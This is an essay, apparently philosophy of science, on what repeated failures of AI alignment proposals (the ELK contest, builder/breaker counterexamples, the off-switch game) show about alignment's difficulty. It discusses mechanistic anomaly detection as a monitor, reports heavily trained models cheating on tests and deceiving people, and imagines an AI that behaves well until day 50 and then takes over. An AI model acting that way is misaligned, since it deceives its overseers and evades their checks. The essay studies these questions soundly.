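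Suppose at most one alignment method works. In a closed list of ten methods, one certainly works, and each is equally likely to be the one. In an open list, each of the ten has a 0.04 probability of working, methods nobody has yet described have a combined probability of 0.4, called the catch-all, and there is a 0.2 probability that no method works. These numbers are only illustrative.

| Methods refuted | Closed list: each remaining method | Open list: each remaining method | Open list: undescribed methods | Open list: no method works |
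|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.40 | 0.20 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 0.06 | 0.63 | 0.31 |
| 10 | impossible | none left | 0.67 | 0.33 |

Refuting nine methods makes the tenth certain in the closed list, but in the open list it only raises the tenth's probability from 0.04 to about 0.06. Most of the probability lost by the nine goes to methods nobody has described. The last row is closest to the position of Christiano and colleagues after their 2021 report, when every fully specified strategy had a counterexample. The undescribed methods are still exactly twice as likely as "no method works", because this calculation ignores anything we might learn from the failures about how hard the problem is.

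A researcher can't calculate the catch-all's share of the probability from the evidence. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic*, that would require knowing how probable the evidence is if every listed hypothesis is false, which hardly anyone knows. Mayo (2000), in *Experimental Practice and an Error Statistical Account of Evidence*, considers this a reason to look for a different account of evidence, because logics of this kind need a complete set of hypotheses, which scientists generally don't have.

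A calculation restricted to the list can still show that a method is improbable. A listed hypothesis can't be more probable overall than it is on the assumption that the answer is on the list. So if the evidence makes a method very improbable compared with the others on the list, it is very improbable overall. But the most probable method on the list may still be improbable overall.

### How big the list should be

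McCoy divides elimination into listing the possibilities and ruling them out, and thinks philosophers have worried too little about the listing. John Norton, whose *Science and Certainty* defends eliminative induction as a source of near certainty, recommends starting with a very large set of theories so that it probably includes the right one. McCoy answers that if size were all that mattered, one could include every logical possibility. The evidence would then rule out only the theories that contradict it, and any number would remain. Anyone using elimination therefore has to leave some possibilities off the list and justify doing so.

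Einstein's theory of gravity shows how a list of candidate theories can look complete when it isn't. Einstein required his equations to conserve energy and momentum, to agree with Newton's theory in ordinary conditions, and to take the same form in every system of coordinates. These requirements, together with a few assumptions about the general form of the equations, left only one candidate. For decades few physicists looked seriously for alternatives. When physicists did look, they found a "zoo" of them, as John Earman puts it in a book McCoy discusses. Earman concluded that earlier physicists had not been justified in giving Einstein's theory a high probability, even though it went on to pass many tests.

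Earman's remedy was to classify possible theories of gravity by their general properties, then look for experiments that could rule out whole classes. This resembles a breaker's attack on a family of proposals, and it can cover theories nobody has written down if they belong to one of the classes. McCoy objects that the classification also needs justifying, because a theory may fall outside it. The same is true of the Alignment Research Center's families. The counterexample to the complexity penalty covers penalties nobody has proposed yet, but not a reporter trained in an entirely different way.

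### Theories nobody has thought of

Kyle Stanford made this difficulty into a general argument about science in *Exceeding Our Grasp* (2006). A century earlier, Pierre Duhem had asked, "Shall we ever dare to assert that no other hypothesis is imaginable?" (quoted in Konstantinou's *Kyle Stanford, “The Problem of Unconceived Alternatives”*, 2022). Stanford argues that elimination is reliable only when people have good reason to think they have considered all the serious possibilities. The history of science suggests they usually haven't. According to Votsis's review of the book, Stanford claims that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that the evidence of their time supported about as well as the accepted ones. Since later scientists did think of them, Stanford infers that today's scientists are probably missing some too.

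Critics have questioned both the novelty and the reach of Stanford's argument. According to *Conceiving the Inconceivable* (Buonocore, Margoni and Pero, 2023), Juha Saatsi doubts that it differs much from the older argument that present theories are probably false because past ones turned out to be. Magnus (2009), in *Inductions, red herrings, and the best explanation*, defends it as deeper than that, because it helps explain why science falls short when it does. Mizrahi argues that if people regularly fail to think of good theories, philosophers presumably also fail to think of good objections, so Stanford's supporters shouldn't believe their own conclusion. Even if Mizrahi is right, his objection gives no reason to think that a particular list of alternatives is complete.

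Another objection is that one scientist may miss an alternative that the scientific community as a whole would find. *Some Difficulties for the Problem of Unconceived Alternatives* (Ruhmkorff, 2011) examines this criticism and two replies to it. The objection matters for alignment because only three people wrote the 2021 report. Most entries to the later prize contest used approaches the organisers had already considered, which suggests that the three hadn't missed much that others would easily think of. But the entrants were responding to a detailed report with its own examples and vocabulary, so they may have searched among the same kinds of approach.

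Dellsén, in *Realism and the absence of rivals*, argues that how likely a theory is to have unknown rivals depends partly on how scientific communities are organised. Finding no rivals is stronger evidence that none exist in a field that rewards people for exploring unusual ideas than in one where everybody extends the same few approaches. If harsh criticism stops newcomers from posting alignment proposals, as some complain, that is a reason to give the catch-all more weight.

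Stanford attributes part of the problem to the limits of human minds. *Should a Historically Motivated Anti-Realist Be a Stanfordite?* quotes his claim that our faculties are "not well-suited" to thinking of every serious theoretical possibility. AI systems might propose alignment methods that people miss, though systems that learned from human writing could miss many of the same ones.

### When a failed search is evidence

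Scientists often trust a theory more because nobody has found another that fits. Dawid, Hartmann and Sprenger (2014), in *The No Alternatives Argument*, ask when this is reasonable. McCoy compares this reasoning to an Easter egg hunt. If many people search a garden thoroughly and find no more eggs, there are probably few left.

For example, suppose a theory has either no serious rivals or many, with equal probability. It has a 90% chance of being right in the first case and 10% in the second, so 50% overall. If there are no rivals, a search will certainly find nothing. If there are many, it will find nothing half the time. After an unsuccessful search, the probability that there are no rivals rises from 1/2 to 2/3, and the probability that the theory is right becomes

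(2/3 × 0.9) + (1/3 × 0.1) ≈ 0.63.

But if rivals are so hard to find that a search would miss them 95% of the time, the theory's probability rises only to about 0.51. So an unsuccessful search is weak evidence for the theory unless people would probably have found any rival that existed.

Some philosophers reject the argument altogether. *Dawid et al.'s no alternatives argument* objects that the argument can't convince an empiricist who doesn't already accept that something other than a theory's own predictions can confirm the theory. Tushar Menon argued that it significantly confirms a theory only when the starting probabilities are chosen implausibly. Dawid answered in *Does the No Alternatives Argument Need Gerrymandering to Be Significant?* that the probabilities it needs are plausible in a successful research field. This defence is harder to use for alignment, which has few earlier cases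 where the only surviving proposal turned out to work.

Alignment also differs because the search may find nothing because no method works. Suppose that, in the open list with nine methods refuted, a long search for new ideas finds none, and researchers halve the weight of undescribed methods relative to everything else. The probability that the surviving method works then rises from about 0.06 to 0.09, but the probability that no method works rises from 0.31 to 0.45. A physicist who finds no rival theory of gravity doesn't face this problem in the same way, because there is some truth about gravity even if nobody discovers it.

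### Why designs differ from hypotheses

Rival hypotheses exclude one another, so when one fails, the others become more probable. But several alignment methods might work. Suppose each of ten methods has a 4% chance of working, independently of the rest. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.34.

Suppose ten alignment methods each have an independent 4% chance of working. If researchers refute nine, the tenth still has a 4% chance, and the chance that any of the ten works falls from 34% to 4%. The refutations save researchers from relying on bad methods, but they don't make the remaining method more likely to work. Sherlock Holmes can reason by elimination only because somebody committed the crime, and he usually expects one culprit, whereas all ten alignment methods might fail.

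Designers can also repair a method that fails, as scientists do with theories. August Kekulé kept the alternating bonds in benzene by supposing that they constantly change places, which would explain why chemists found only three versions. A repair like that makes a theory suspect if its only purpose is to avoid a refutation, because the evidence didn't change benzene itself. A patched alignment method, by contrast, really is a different method, and it may work however clumsy the patch is. But researchers then have to count it as a new candidate, and a list of refuted methods can keep growing without covering the next patch.

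Two methods that fail separately might succeed together. Ten methods can form 1,013 combinations of two or more, and refuting each method on its own doesn't refute any of these combinations. To refute a combination, the breaker needs a world in which every part fails at once, like the one with nine unfavourable facts in the ELK contest. If two reporters each miss 10% of thefts and their mistakes are independent, they both miss only 1%, but if they fail for the same reason, the second reporter adds nothing.

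Finally, whether a method has failed depends on the standard it had to meet. Suppose a breaker who applies the worst-case standard would find an accepted counterexample to every method that doesn't work in practice, and also to 80% of those that do. Go back to the open list, and suppose the breaker has found counterexamples to nine methods and hasn't examined the tenth. The nine had a total probability of 0.36 and now have

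(0.8 × 0.36) / (0.8 × 0.36 + 0.64) ≈ 0.31.

A table of results would list nine methods as broken, but the chance that at least one of them works in practice would be almost as high as before. If the tenth method survived the same breaker, it would have to work, because by assumption this breaker defeats every method that doesn't. A demanding standard therefore makes failure weak evidence about whether a method works in practice, and survival strong evidence. Real breakers miss some flaws, so surviving a real breaker would prove less.

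### What a counterexample can do besides refute

Imre Lakatos studied how mathematicians respond to counterexamples. Lakatos (1963), in *Proofs and Refutations (I)*, imagines a class discussing a conjecture about polyhedra, which are solids with flat faces. If *V*, *E* and *F* are the numbers of corners, edges and faces, the conjecture is that

*V* − *E* + *F* = 2.

A cube has 8 corners, 12 edges and 6 faces, and 8 − 12 + 6 = 2. The teacher offers a proof that starts by removing one face, stretching the rest flat and drawing diagonals until every region is a triangle. Each diagonal adds one edge and one region, so the total doesn't change. The teacher then takes the triangles away one at a time, in an order that also preserves the total, until only one is left. That triangle gives a total of 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, and putting back the missing face makes 2.

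A student then describes a cube with a smaller cube-shaped hollow inside it. This solid has 16 corners, 24 edges and 12 faces, so corners minus edges plus faces equals 4. The class could give up the conjecture, but Lakatos describes other responses, most of which also occur in alignment research.

| Response | What the mathematician does | A similar move in alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Surrender | Gives up the conjecture | Christiano and colleagues drop the strategy of training on easy questions |
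| Monster-barring | Redefines "polyhedron" so that the hollow cube isn't one | A builder says no real predictor is a tidy Bayes net |
| Exception-barring | Claims the formula only for solids without dents or holes | A designer guarantees a classifier only against changes up to *ε* |
| Monster-adjustment | Counts the 12 star-shaped faces of a spiky solid as 60 triangles, so that the total is 2 instead of −6 | A defender of the off-switch game says the robot is right not to defer to a confused person |
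| Lemma-incorporation | Finds the step of the proof that fails and makes it a condition of the theorem | Someone adds to the off-switch theorem that the AI's model of people contains no serious error |

Monster-barring, or dismissing a counterexample as illegitimate, can be justified. Christiano's story about the atom-by-atom simulation, for example, was impossible. But developers can't change what training produces by redefining it, the way mathematicians can exclude a shape by redefining "polyhedron". If a predictor turns out to contain a tidy Bayes net, the builder's objection to that counterexample won't protect the diamond.

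Lakatos preferred lemma-incorporation because it improves the theorem. The proof assumes that any polyhedron with one face removed will stretch flat. The hollow cube won't, because its inner and outer surfaces aren't connected. *Lakatos as Dialectical Realist* (2009) describes how mathematicians go back through a proof after a counterexample to find the false assumption, or "guilty lemma", which may have been hidden. The philosopher Gregory Currie explains why there must be one. If a counterexample contradicts the conclusion but none of the stated premises, those premises don't establish the conclusion, so a premise is missing. The class can then restrict the theorem to solids that do stretch flat, which is less arbitrary than excluding the hollow cube by name.

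Demski's breaker rules out a builder's plan by describing a case in which all of the builder's assumptions hold and the plan still fails. In the off-switch game, counterexamples to the theorem showed that its result depends on how reliable the person is, what information the person and the robot share, and whether the programmers made mistakes. None of these papers produced a robot that always defers, but researchers now know much better what such a robot would need.

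A guilty lemma is harder to find when a proposal comes with no argument that it should work. Christiano and colleagues gave informal arguments for their penalties, so the breaker could attack a particular step, such as the claim that translating takes fewer bits than simulating a person. Turning that step into a condition narrows the proposal to using the complexity penalty only on predictors small enough for the translator to be simpler than the simulation. That would be enough for a mathematician, since a theorem about small predictors would be true whether or not anyone builds one, but a developer would also have to find out whether their own predictor is small enough, and nobody knows how to measure that.

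## What a record of failures says about difficulty

Many able people have proposed ways to align AI, and critics have found something wrong with all of them, so some people conclude that alignment must be very hard. They are arguing from the whole list of failures, not from any one counterexample. The argument has some force, because a long run of failures is more likely if working methods are rare. But how much force it has depends on how good the attempts were, and even the length of the run depends on how one counts.

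### Counting the attempts

Suppose every new proposal has the same unknown chance *p* of working, and all values of *p* between 0 and 1 seem equally likely at the start. The probability of *n* failures in a row is (1 − *p*)*ⁿ*, so after *n* failures the chance that the next proposal works is

∫₀¹ *p*(1 − *p*)*ⁿ* d*p* / ∫₀¹ (1 − *p*)*ⁿ* d*p* = 1/(*n* + 2).

The ELK prize contest received 197 proposals. They weren't independent, since the organisers could sort most of them into families that shared a counterexample. If the entries count as eight failed families, the next family has a 1/10 chance of success. If they count as 197 independent failures, the next proposal has a 1/199 chance, or about 0.5%. The 10% figure seems more accurate for a new idea, because an entry that repeats a broken idea adds very little evidence. However, nobody has a rule for where one family ends and another begins,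 and splitting each family in two would change the figure to 1/18, or about 6%.

The result also depends on what counts as success. If the 32 prize-winning proposals count as successes, the general form of the rule, (successes + 1)/(attempts + 2), gives the next entry a 33/199 chance of success, or about 17%.

Starting with all values of *p* equally likely is a strong assumption. It makes a world where 90% of proposals work as likely as one where 10% do, and it gives no weight to the possibility that nothing works. The table compares two people who both start with a 20% probability that no method works, but disagree about how common working methods are if any exist.

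| If some methods work, how common are they? | No method works: before | After 8 failures | After 197 failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any success rate is equally likely | 20% | 69% | 98% |
| One proposal in 1,000 works | 20% | 20% | 23% |

The second person learns almost nothing, because even if one proposal in 1,000 works, there is an 82% chance that 197 in a row would fail. The failures are therefore good evidence that alignment isn't so easy that a typical proposal would work, but poor evidence about whether it is very hard or impossible.

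### Who made the attempts and who judged them

The contest's entries varied a lot in quality, and some were only rough ideas. When someone fails to solve a problem in a weekend, we learn little about whether more work would solve it.

Few people have worked on AI safety problems for long. According to a summary by Bergal (2019), Christiano thought in 2019 that researchers' failure to solve many of these problems so far shouldn't be much evidence about how difficult they are. He also thought that many theoretical problems are either solvable within 100 years or provably impossible. On that view, we would expect a small group to fail for a few years even if a solution exists. In the interview that Bergal summarized, AI Impacts' *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, he called the field neglected but tractable.

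Breakers also choose what to attack. If they examine only the forty weakest-looking proposals out of a hundred, forty failures are weak evidence about the other sixty. But a breaker who attacks only the most respected proposals and defeats them all has found stronger evidence of difficulty than one who picks at random. Critics of alignment proposals have attacked both kinds, and I know of nobody who has drawn a random sample.

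The worst-case standard probably matters more than any of this. Suppose one proposal in 20 would work in practice. If breakers refuted only the proposals that wouldn't work, the chance of 197 failures in a row would be about 1 in 24,000. But if breakers applying the worst-case standard also refute 80% of the proposals that would work, only one proposal in 100 survives, and the chance rises to about 14%.

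A selection effect supports pessimism about alignment. In his reply to Yudkowsky, *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, Christiano points out that researchers in other fields often choose problems because they look tractable or only just out of reach. People chose to work on alignment because it is important, and "there is no one ensuring that the game is 'fair'". So it would be a mistake to expect alignment to be solved just because scientists eventually solve most of the problems they work on.

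### What Yudkowsky, Christiano and Pope conclude

Yudkowsky sometimes argues from failed attempts. In his 2022 list of reasons to expect disaster, he cites MIRI's unsuccessful work on the shutdown problem and says he can immediately point to gaping holes in every candidate plan. But most of the list consists of specific arguments about why methods would fail, and he denies that alignment is impossible in principle. He guesses that people could build an aligned superintelligence in about six months if they had a textbook from a hundred years in the future containing the simple ideas that work. He thinks they could find those ideas themselves within a century if they had unlimited retries. He considers the problem lethal because people have little time and can't retry after the first critical failure.

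He also describes a pattern in which optimistic newcomers take on a problem, find out how hard it is, and become cynical veterans. In alignment there may be no veterans, because the first major failure would kill everyone, so he wants people to adopt the veterans' pessimism in advance. This is reasonable if the pattern holds, but he has to assume that alignment is harder than it looks.

A commenter on Christiano's reply complained that Yudkowsky switches between claiming that a given approach doesn't obviously solve alignment and claiming that nobody can solve alignment in the time available. A list of broken proposals directly supports the first claim, but the second also requires an argument about future proposals.

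Christiano agrees that developers have to get alignment right on the first critical try, but he thinks they can learn from experiments and failures before it. This was also his main disagreement with Gabriel Alfour of the AI company Conjecture in a December 2022 discussion. Alfour thought that researchers can't easily tell whether they are making progress, because the central concepts are abstract and people are bad at breaking them down, testing them or even agreeing about them. He also expected methods that work in the laboratory to fail in more complicated settings, such as when a model can take notes on the internet instead of having to keep everything it knows in its own network.

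Christiano answered that most plausible approaches allow much better feedback than this. If a method depends on understanding a model's internals, researchers can check whether they understand the internals of a model that isn't yet dangerous. He thought they could almost certainly study reward hacking, where a model gets a high score without doing what its developers wanted, before it becomes catastrophic. He thought it more likely than not that they could do the same for models that behave well in training but pursue other aims later, if such models appear.

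If Christiano is right, the failures on paper are weak evidence of how research will go once people can experiment on models that show the problem. The experiments so far partly support him, since they have measured how often a probe follows a person's opinion instead of the truth. Alfour's second worry is harder to dismiss, because Kutasov and colleagues found that some alignment training improved a model's score on one test without improving its results in a broader audit.

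Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher who put the chance of doom at around 5% in 2023, disputes the comparison with security and rocketry that underlies much of this pessimism. Yudkowsky thinks that people who can break AI systems understand them better than people who build working ones. Pope replies that this is true in computer security because it has clear signs of whether a system is broken, which alignment lacks. He would rather compare alignment with ordinary machine-learning research, where many problems turned out easier than Yudkowsky and other veterans had expected. They hadn't expected neural networks to work nearly as well as they do.

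Pope also mentions that people tried many approaches to getting good performance out of computers, most of which didn't work very well. He uses this to argue that the current approach is likely to last. But this long record of failures also ended in a method that worked, and few people could have told from the record alone that it was about to end. Capabilities research did have the advantage that everyone could see when a program started to recognise images or translate a sentence.

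### Views from inside the laboratories

Since then, developers have had some success at fixing misbehaviour they can see. Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, writes in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that he was getting nervous in early 2025, when heavily trained models were cheating on tests and deceiving people. He wrote an internal memo about it, which he says "didn't age well". Automated audits found large improvements in successive Claude models over six months of that year, and his most important lesson was how well simple interventions worked. He now thinks alignment looks increasingly solvable.

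Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) likewise finds that models are becoming more aligned as they become more capable, but not enough to match the higher stakes.

Leike still considers the hard problem unsolved. People can read and understand what current models do, which he calls alignment "on easy mode". Many present methods won't work the same way once people can no longer do this. His team spent a good part of 2025 on tasks that are both hard to do and hard to grade, made little progress, and doesn't really know why.

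Evan Hubinger, who leads a team at Anthropic, makes a similar point using his colleague Chris Olah's scale of difficulty, which runs from trivial, through building a steam engine and the Apollo programme, to solving P versus NP. If developers only have to train away bad behaviour that they can easily detect, alignment is about as hard as building a steam engine, and Hubinger expects them to succeed. He thinks it could well be as hard as Apollo but is somewhat sceptical that it is as hard as P versus NP.

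According to Hubinger, the evidence so far doesn't rule out the harder levels, because researchers haven't encountered the hard versions of the problem. The misaligned models they have found mostly wrote down their bad reasoning or misbehaved openly. In early 2024 he gave a 20–25% chance of catastrophe from training models to pursue long-term goals in the real world, which he considered the most serious of three dangers. By late 2025 developers had done so little of this training that he had hardly any results to revise that estimate with.

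The failures on paper involve enormous imaginary predictors, and the successes involve models whose work people can still check, so neither shows what happens when people try to align the systems they are worried about. Hubinger hopes to narrow this gap with "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately make misaligned. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* explains that success and failure can be measured in these settings. I'd count repeated failures on realistic model organisms as much better evidence of difficulty than another hundred contest entries.

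### Long-unsolved problems that fell in 2026

Mathematics has much longer records of failure, and many of them ended in 2026. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture from 1859 about the distribution of prime numbers, is one of seven Millennium Prize Problems. Mathematicians had solved only one of the seven by the start of 2026 (Pagel, 2026, *What does it mean anymore to be a human mathematician?*). If each year from 1860 to 2025 counts as a failed attempt, the rule from the ELK example gives the Riemann hypothesis a 1/168 chance, or about 0.6%, of being settled in 2026. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof on 20 November he had found with Claude.

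A single surprise wouldn't prove much, since events with a 0.6% chance do happen. But *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) counts 32 of the 100 most-discussed open problems as resolved within six months, more than in all the years from 1992 to 2025. At the average rate for those years, we would expect less than half a problem to be resolved in six months.

The rule failed because it assumes that the chance of success stays the same, and different searchers were now working on the same problems. The earlier failures reflected what human mathematicians could do with the time and attention they had, as well as how hard the problems were.

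Some problems stayed open mainly because they got little attention. Paul Erdős left hundreds of problems, many of them obscure, and a website tracks which are still open. Quanta Magazine (2026) reports that 111 of them changed from "open" to "solved" on the site between the start of 2024 and August 2025, and that some of these had been solved years earlier but nobody had updated the list.

In other cases the necessary methods existed but nobody had combined them. On 6 October OpenAI released papers on 372 open problems. In Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026), the mathematician Roman Sauer recognised one of his favourite tricks in the solutions to two problems that "could not be farther apart". Another result proved part of the Riemann hypothesis by making two existing methods compatible. In *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026), one mathematician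 described it as an intermediate result that no one had imagined proving without also proving the full hypothesis. Recombination does not explain all the results, however. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026) describes clever new ideas in all 372 papers that mathematicians have yet to understand.

Failed attempts can also share an assumption that turns out to be unnecessary. In 1970 mathematicians proved that no algorithm can tell, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. The same question for fractions stayed open because nobody could find a suitable way to define the whole numbers in terms of fractions. The proof in OpenAI's release doesn't define them at all, so the failed definitions were evidence about only one approach.

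The Jacobian conjecture, which dates from 1939, is a claim about when certain polynomial formulas can be reversed. Attempts to prove it in full generality failed for 87 years because it was false, and an AI model found a counterexample in July. A pessimist about alignment can fairly cite this case to argue that proposals may keep failing because no method meets the standard. The record of failures would look much the same if a method did exist and researchers had missed it.

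AI systems fail at mathematics too, and their failures are just as hard to interpret. Leech and colleagues report that OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 results, 63% of which it counts as full solutions. By that count, it fully solved about 6% of the problems, typically after a few hours of computing. For an earlier set of ten solved problems, Willison (2026), in *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, noted that OpenAI hadn't disclosed how many others it had tried. A commenter on Understanding AI guessed that the success rate was at most 1–5%, and recalled an OpenAI researcher saying that attempts on the Millennium problems had failed. A few months later, a different company's model helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. Even a recent failure by a very strong searcher can be weak evidence that the next attempt will fail.

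### Where the comparison with mathematics breaks down

Mathematicians can check an answer with much less work than it takes to find one. Fortune (2026) reports that others had already verified the Jacobian result by the time a mathematician in London woke up the next morning. Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis came as 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. An AI system can try thousands of ideas under these conditions because the bad ones are easy to reject.

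Researchers have no comparable way to confirm that an alignment method works. A computer can check a theorem about a method, but someone still has to decide whether the theorem's assumptions describe a real AI. A similar problem arises even in mathematics. A few days after OpenAI's release, 42% of the results had complete Lean proofs, but nobody had confirmed that the formal statements matched the original problems. The statement of the partial result on the Riemann hypothesis is nine lines long, which leaves little room for error. No one has written a comparably short formal statement of what it means for an AI to do what its developers intend.

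The mathematical problems were also a selected group. Tao (2026) points out that anyone can generate unlimited open problems, such as finding a very distant digit of pi, but that most are too easy or too far beyond known techniques to teach anybody anything. Problems become famous partly because experts think an answer is conceivable and would be interesting. *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) uses progress on existing lists of problems as a crude measure of acceleration, which at least stops people from choosing the problems after seeing the answers. But the problems on those lists had already been selected for these qualities, and alignment never went through a selection like that.

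Wrong answers in mathematics also do little harm. OpenAI withdrew three of its proofs and repaired fourteen others within days, and nobody was hurt. Alignment researchers can safely make mistakes like that on paper or with weak models, but not with the first system capable of causing a catastrophe.

Still, the mathematics of 2026 should make people less confident that alignment is out of reach just because human researchers haven't solved it. Better searchers might find a method quickly if one exists. But those searchers would be AI systems, and people would need a reason to trust their answers. Leike replies that nobody has to align a superintelligence directly. Developers need a model that is as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust more than themselves, and he expects to be able to understand its work because alignment is their own field. If people could eventually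 have solved the problem, so could such a model.

A commenter on Leike's essay objected that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, whereas copies of one model would tend to make the same ones. Subtle misjudgements could then run through the whole research process with no one independent to catch them. Counting failures would also raise the same difficulty as counting the contest entries. If copies of a single model proposed a thousand methods and other copies broke them all, the thousand failures might amount to very few independent ones. If the copies agreed that one of the methods worked, their judgements wouldn't be independent either.

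## Whether elimination is progress when no method survives

The number of broken proposals is weak evidence of how hard alignment is, but researchers may still have gained something by breaking them. Whether that counts as progress depends on how progress is defined, and philosophers of science have proposed four main definitions.

### Four accounts of progress

Alexander Bird thinks a field makes progress when the people in it come to know more. They need good grounds for their beliefs, so a lucky guess doesn't count. Ilkka Niiniluoto thinks progress means getting closer to the truth. Newton's theory of gravity is false, but it is closer to the truth than earlier theories, so physicists made progress by adopting it. Larry Laudan thought a field progresses by solving more problems, or more important ones, without creating too many new ones, whether or not its theories are true. Finnur Dellsén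 thinks progress is growth in understanding, which means that people can correctly explain or predict more than before, even if they don't yet know that the explanation is right. Dellsén counts Einstein's 1905 explanation of why tiny particles jitter in a liquid as progress, although Einstein didn't yet have good evidence for it.

| What progress is | Does breaking a proposal count? | On what condition |
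|---|---|---|
| More knowledge (Bird) | Yes | The counterexample is sound, and people conclude no more than it supports |
| Closeness to truth (Niiniluoto) | Usually | People had overrated the proposal, and don't now reject methods that work |
| Problems solved (Laudan) | Not by itself | A later proposal handles the case that broke this one |
| Understanding (Dellsén) | Yes | People can explain the failure, or predict which other proposals will fail |

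Bird's condition is easy to violate. The counterexample to the complexity penalty is good grounds for believing that the penalty fails if the predictor is large enough. Someone who concludes from it that the penalty won't work on any real network has gone beyond those grounds, so they don't know this even if it is true.

Closeness to truth depends on how one measures it. If only the seventh of ten methods works, a pessimist who rejects all ten is right about nine, while an optimist who accepts all ten is right about one. By a simple count the pessimist is much closer to the truth, but would never build the method that works. The optimist would be closer only if the seventh method counted for more than the other nine combined.

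On Laudan's account, an unsolved problem counts against a theory only once a rival theory has solved it. The human simulator would therefore count against the baseline strategy only once some other strategy could handle it. Christiano and colleagues thought several of their penalties could handle the simplest version of that counterexample, so Laudan could call this progress even though each penalty later failed in a harder case.

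Dellsén's account fits the work best. The judges of the ELK prize could sort most entries by the counterexample that defeated them, which they couldn't have done if each entry had failed for an unrelated reason. The game can also show people what they don't understand. In *Builder/Breaker for Deconfusion*, Demski writes that players keep running into the same terms, such as "agent", "values" and "optimization", and can't finish their plans because nobody can define them well enough.

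But all four accounts are about what people learn. Researchers could learn a lot about failed methods and still be no closer to one that works.

### An argument that broken proposals bring a method closer

Someone who thinks they are nearer needs roughly these premises:

1. An accepted counterexample shows that a proposal fails in a case that matters.
2. It also rules out other proposals with the same flaw.
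3. There are few enough families of proposals that ruling some out makes the search noticeably shorter.
4. Builders don't refill the list with variants that have the same flaw.
5. Researchers wouldn't have got further by spending the time on building.

The first premise is true only if the breaker's counterexample could plausibly arise, and Turner complained that people forget to check whether it could. The second premise has the most support, because a predictor of unlimited size defeats nearly every complexity penalty at once.

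The third premise fails if there are infinitely many families of proposals. If exactly one of 20 families contains a working method and each takes a month to examine, the search takes 10.5 months on average. Ruling out ten families at the start cuts this to 5.5 months. With 1,000 families, ruling out ten only cuts the average from 500.5 months to 495.5, and with infinitely many it makes no difference.

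A defender can answer that builders don't pick families at random, because a good counterexample suggests what the next proposal needs. That helps however many proposals there are. After the human simulator had proved a counterexample to every attempt at better data, builders looked for training methods that also take account of the model's structure. Christiano and colleagues add that if any method can win their game, aiming for the worst case greatly narrows the search.

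This answer works only if builders use the counterexample, which is the subject of the fourth premise. A patched proposal is an advance if the breaker has to assume something new to defeat it. In the prize contest, for example, some entries forced the judges to assume that a reporter could quickly find an entire false world in which to hide a message. But if the breaker can repeat the old argument word for word, the patch has only added an item to the list.

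The fifth premise is about time. Suppose 5% of proposals work and properly testing one takes 50 weeks. Suppose also that a breaker can examine a proposal on paper in one week and rejects 90% of those that wouldn't work. The average time needed to find a working method then depends on how many good proposals the breaker rejects.

| Procedure | Good proposals wrongly rejected | Average time to find a working method |
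|---|---|---|
| Test everything | none | 1,000 weeks |
| Break first, then test | none | 165 weeks |
| Break first, then test | 80% | 625 weeks |
| Break first, then test | 95% | 2,350 weeks |

With these invented figures, breaking saves time unless the breaker rejects more than about 88% of the good proposals. The Alignment Research Center (ARC) acknowledges on its website that working this way may completely miss strategies that exploit the structure of realistic models. The calculation also assumes that a test reveals whether a method works. If tests on current models can't show whether a method will work on later ones, testing every proposal is less useful than the table suggests.

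Demski calls elimination "a fine type of progress" even when a breaker can refute a plan only one version at a time. That breaker can't use the second premise, so the argument depends heavily on the third and fourth. Ruling out versions one by one helps if the builder will eventually run out of them.

### From honest reporters to explanations

ARC is a good test of this argument because it deliberately worked by elimination and has published several accounts of what it did next. In December 2021, Christiano and colleagues were optimistic about making significant progress by the end of 2022, either by getting closer to a solution or by learning what makes the problem difficult. Christiano gave a 25% chance of major progress within a year that would qualitatively change their picture, and a 50% chance that a worst-case solution is possible.

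When the penalties failed, the researchers' favourite remaining idea was to ask why a reporter's answers are consistent, and over the following year they moved almost entirely to it. The Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* describes the resulting version. Normally, a model predicts that the diamond will look the same in every frame because a solid object is sitting there reflecting light. If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two frames, the picture still doesn't change, but now because the robber chose a fake that looks right. A program that had the normal explanation could detect that it no longer applied and raise an alarm, without understanding the theft or translating the model's concepts into human ones.

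To do this, the program has to determine which reasons are normal. Developers choose a limit *ε*, larger than the share of training cases that tampering could account for. A set of reasons is "plausibly good" if it accounts for at least 1 − *ε* of the training cases. In a simple version, the program raises an alarm if it can find a plausibly good set that doesn't explain the new case. The table shows two vaults with made-up training data and *ε* = 1%.

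| Why the diamond looks safe | Share of cases in vault A | Share of cases in vault B |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 95% | 99.1% |
| The vault stops a thief | 4.5% | 0.4% |
| Someone tampers with the camera | 0.5% | 0.5% |

In vault A, a set must include both of the first two reasons to reach 99%, so only tampering sets off the alarm. In vault B, the first reason is enough, so the program raises an alarm when the vault works as intended and stops a thief.

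ARC itself saw this problem and suggested adding a pressure plate under the diamond. On a quiet day and after a failed theft, the camera and the plate both give normal readings because the diamond is safe. Tampering produces the same readings even when the diamond isn't safe. A program might therefore look for the point where the explanations of the two readings meet. ARC mostly set this idea aside until it better understood what an explanation was.

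Mark Xu, who helped write the 2021 report, discussed the same difficulty on Daniel Filan's podcast. Filan imagined an AI that plans to behave well until day 50 and then take over. If training stops at day 40, Xu said, part of the explanation for the AI's good behaviour is that its date check always gives the same result. On day 50 the result changes, which sets off an alarm. But a harmless model trained only on dates before 2024 might set off the same alarm on New Year's Day. Xu thought developers could tolerate this for cases drawn from the same source as the training data, because after a million clean examples a new kind of event should turn up only about once in a million cases. The problem is harder when the world changes and new cases no longer resemble the training data.

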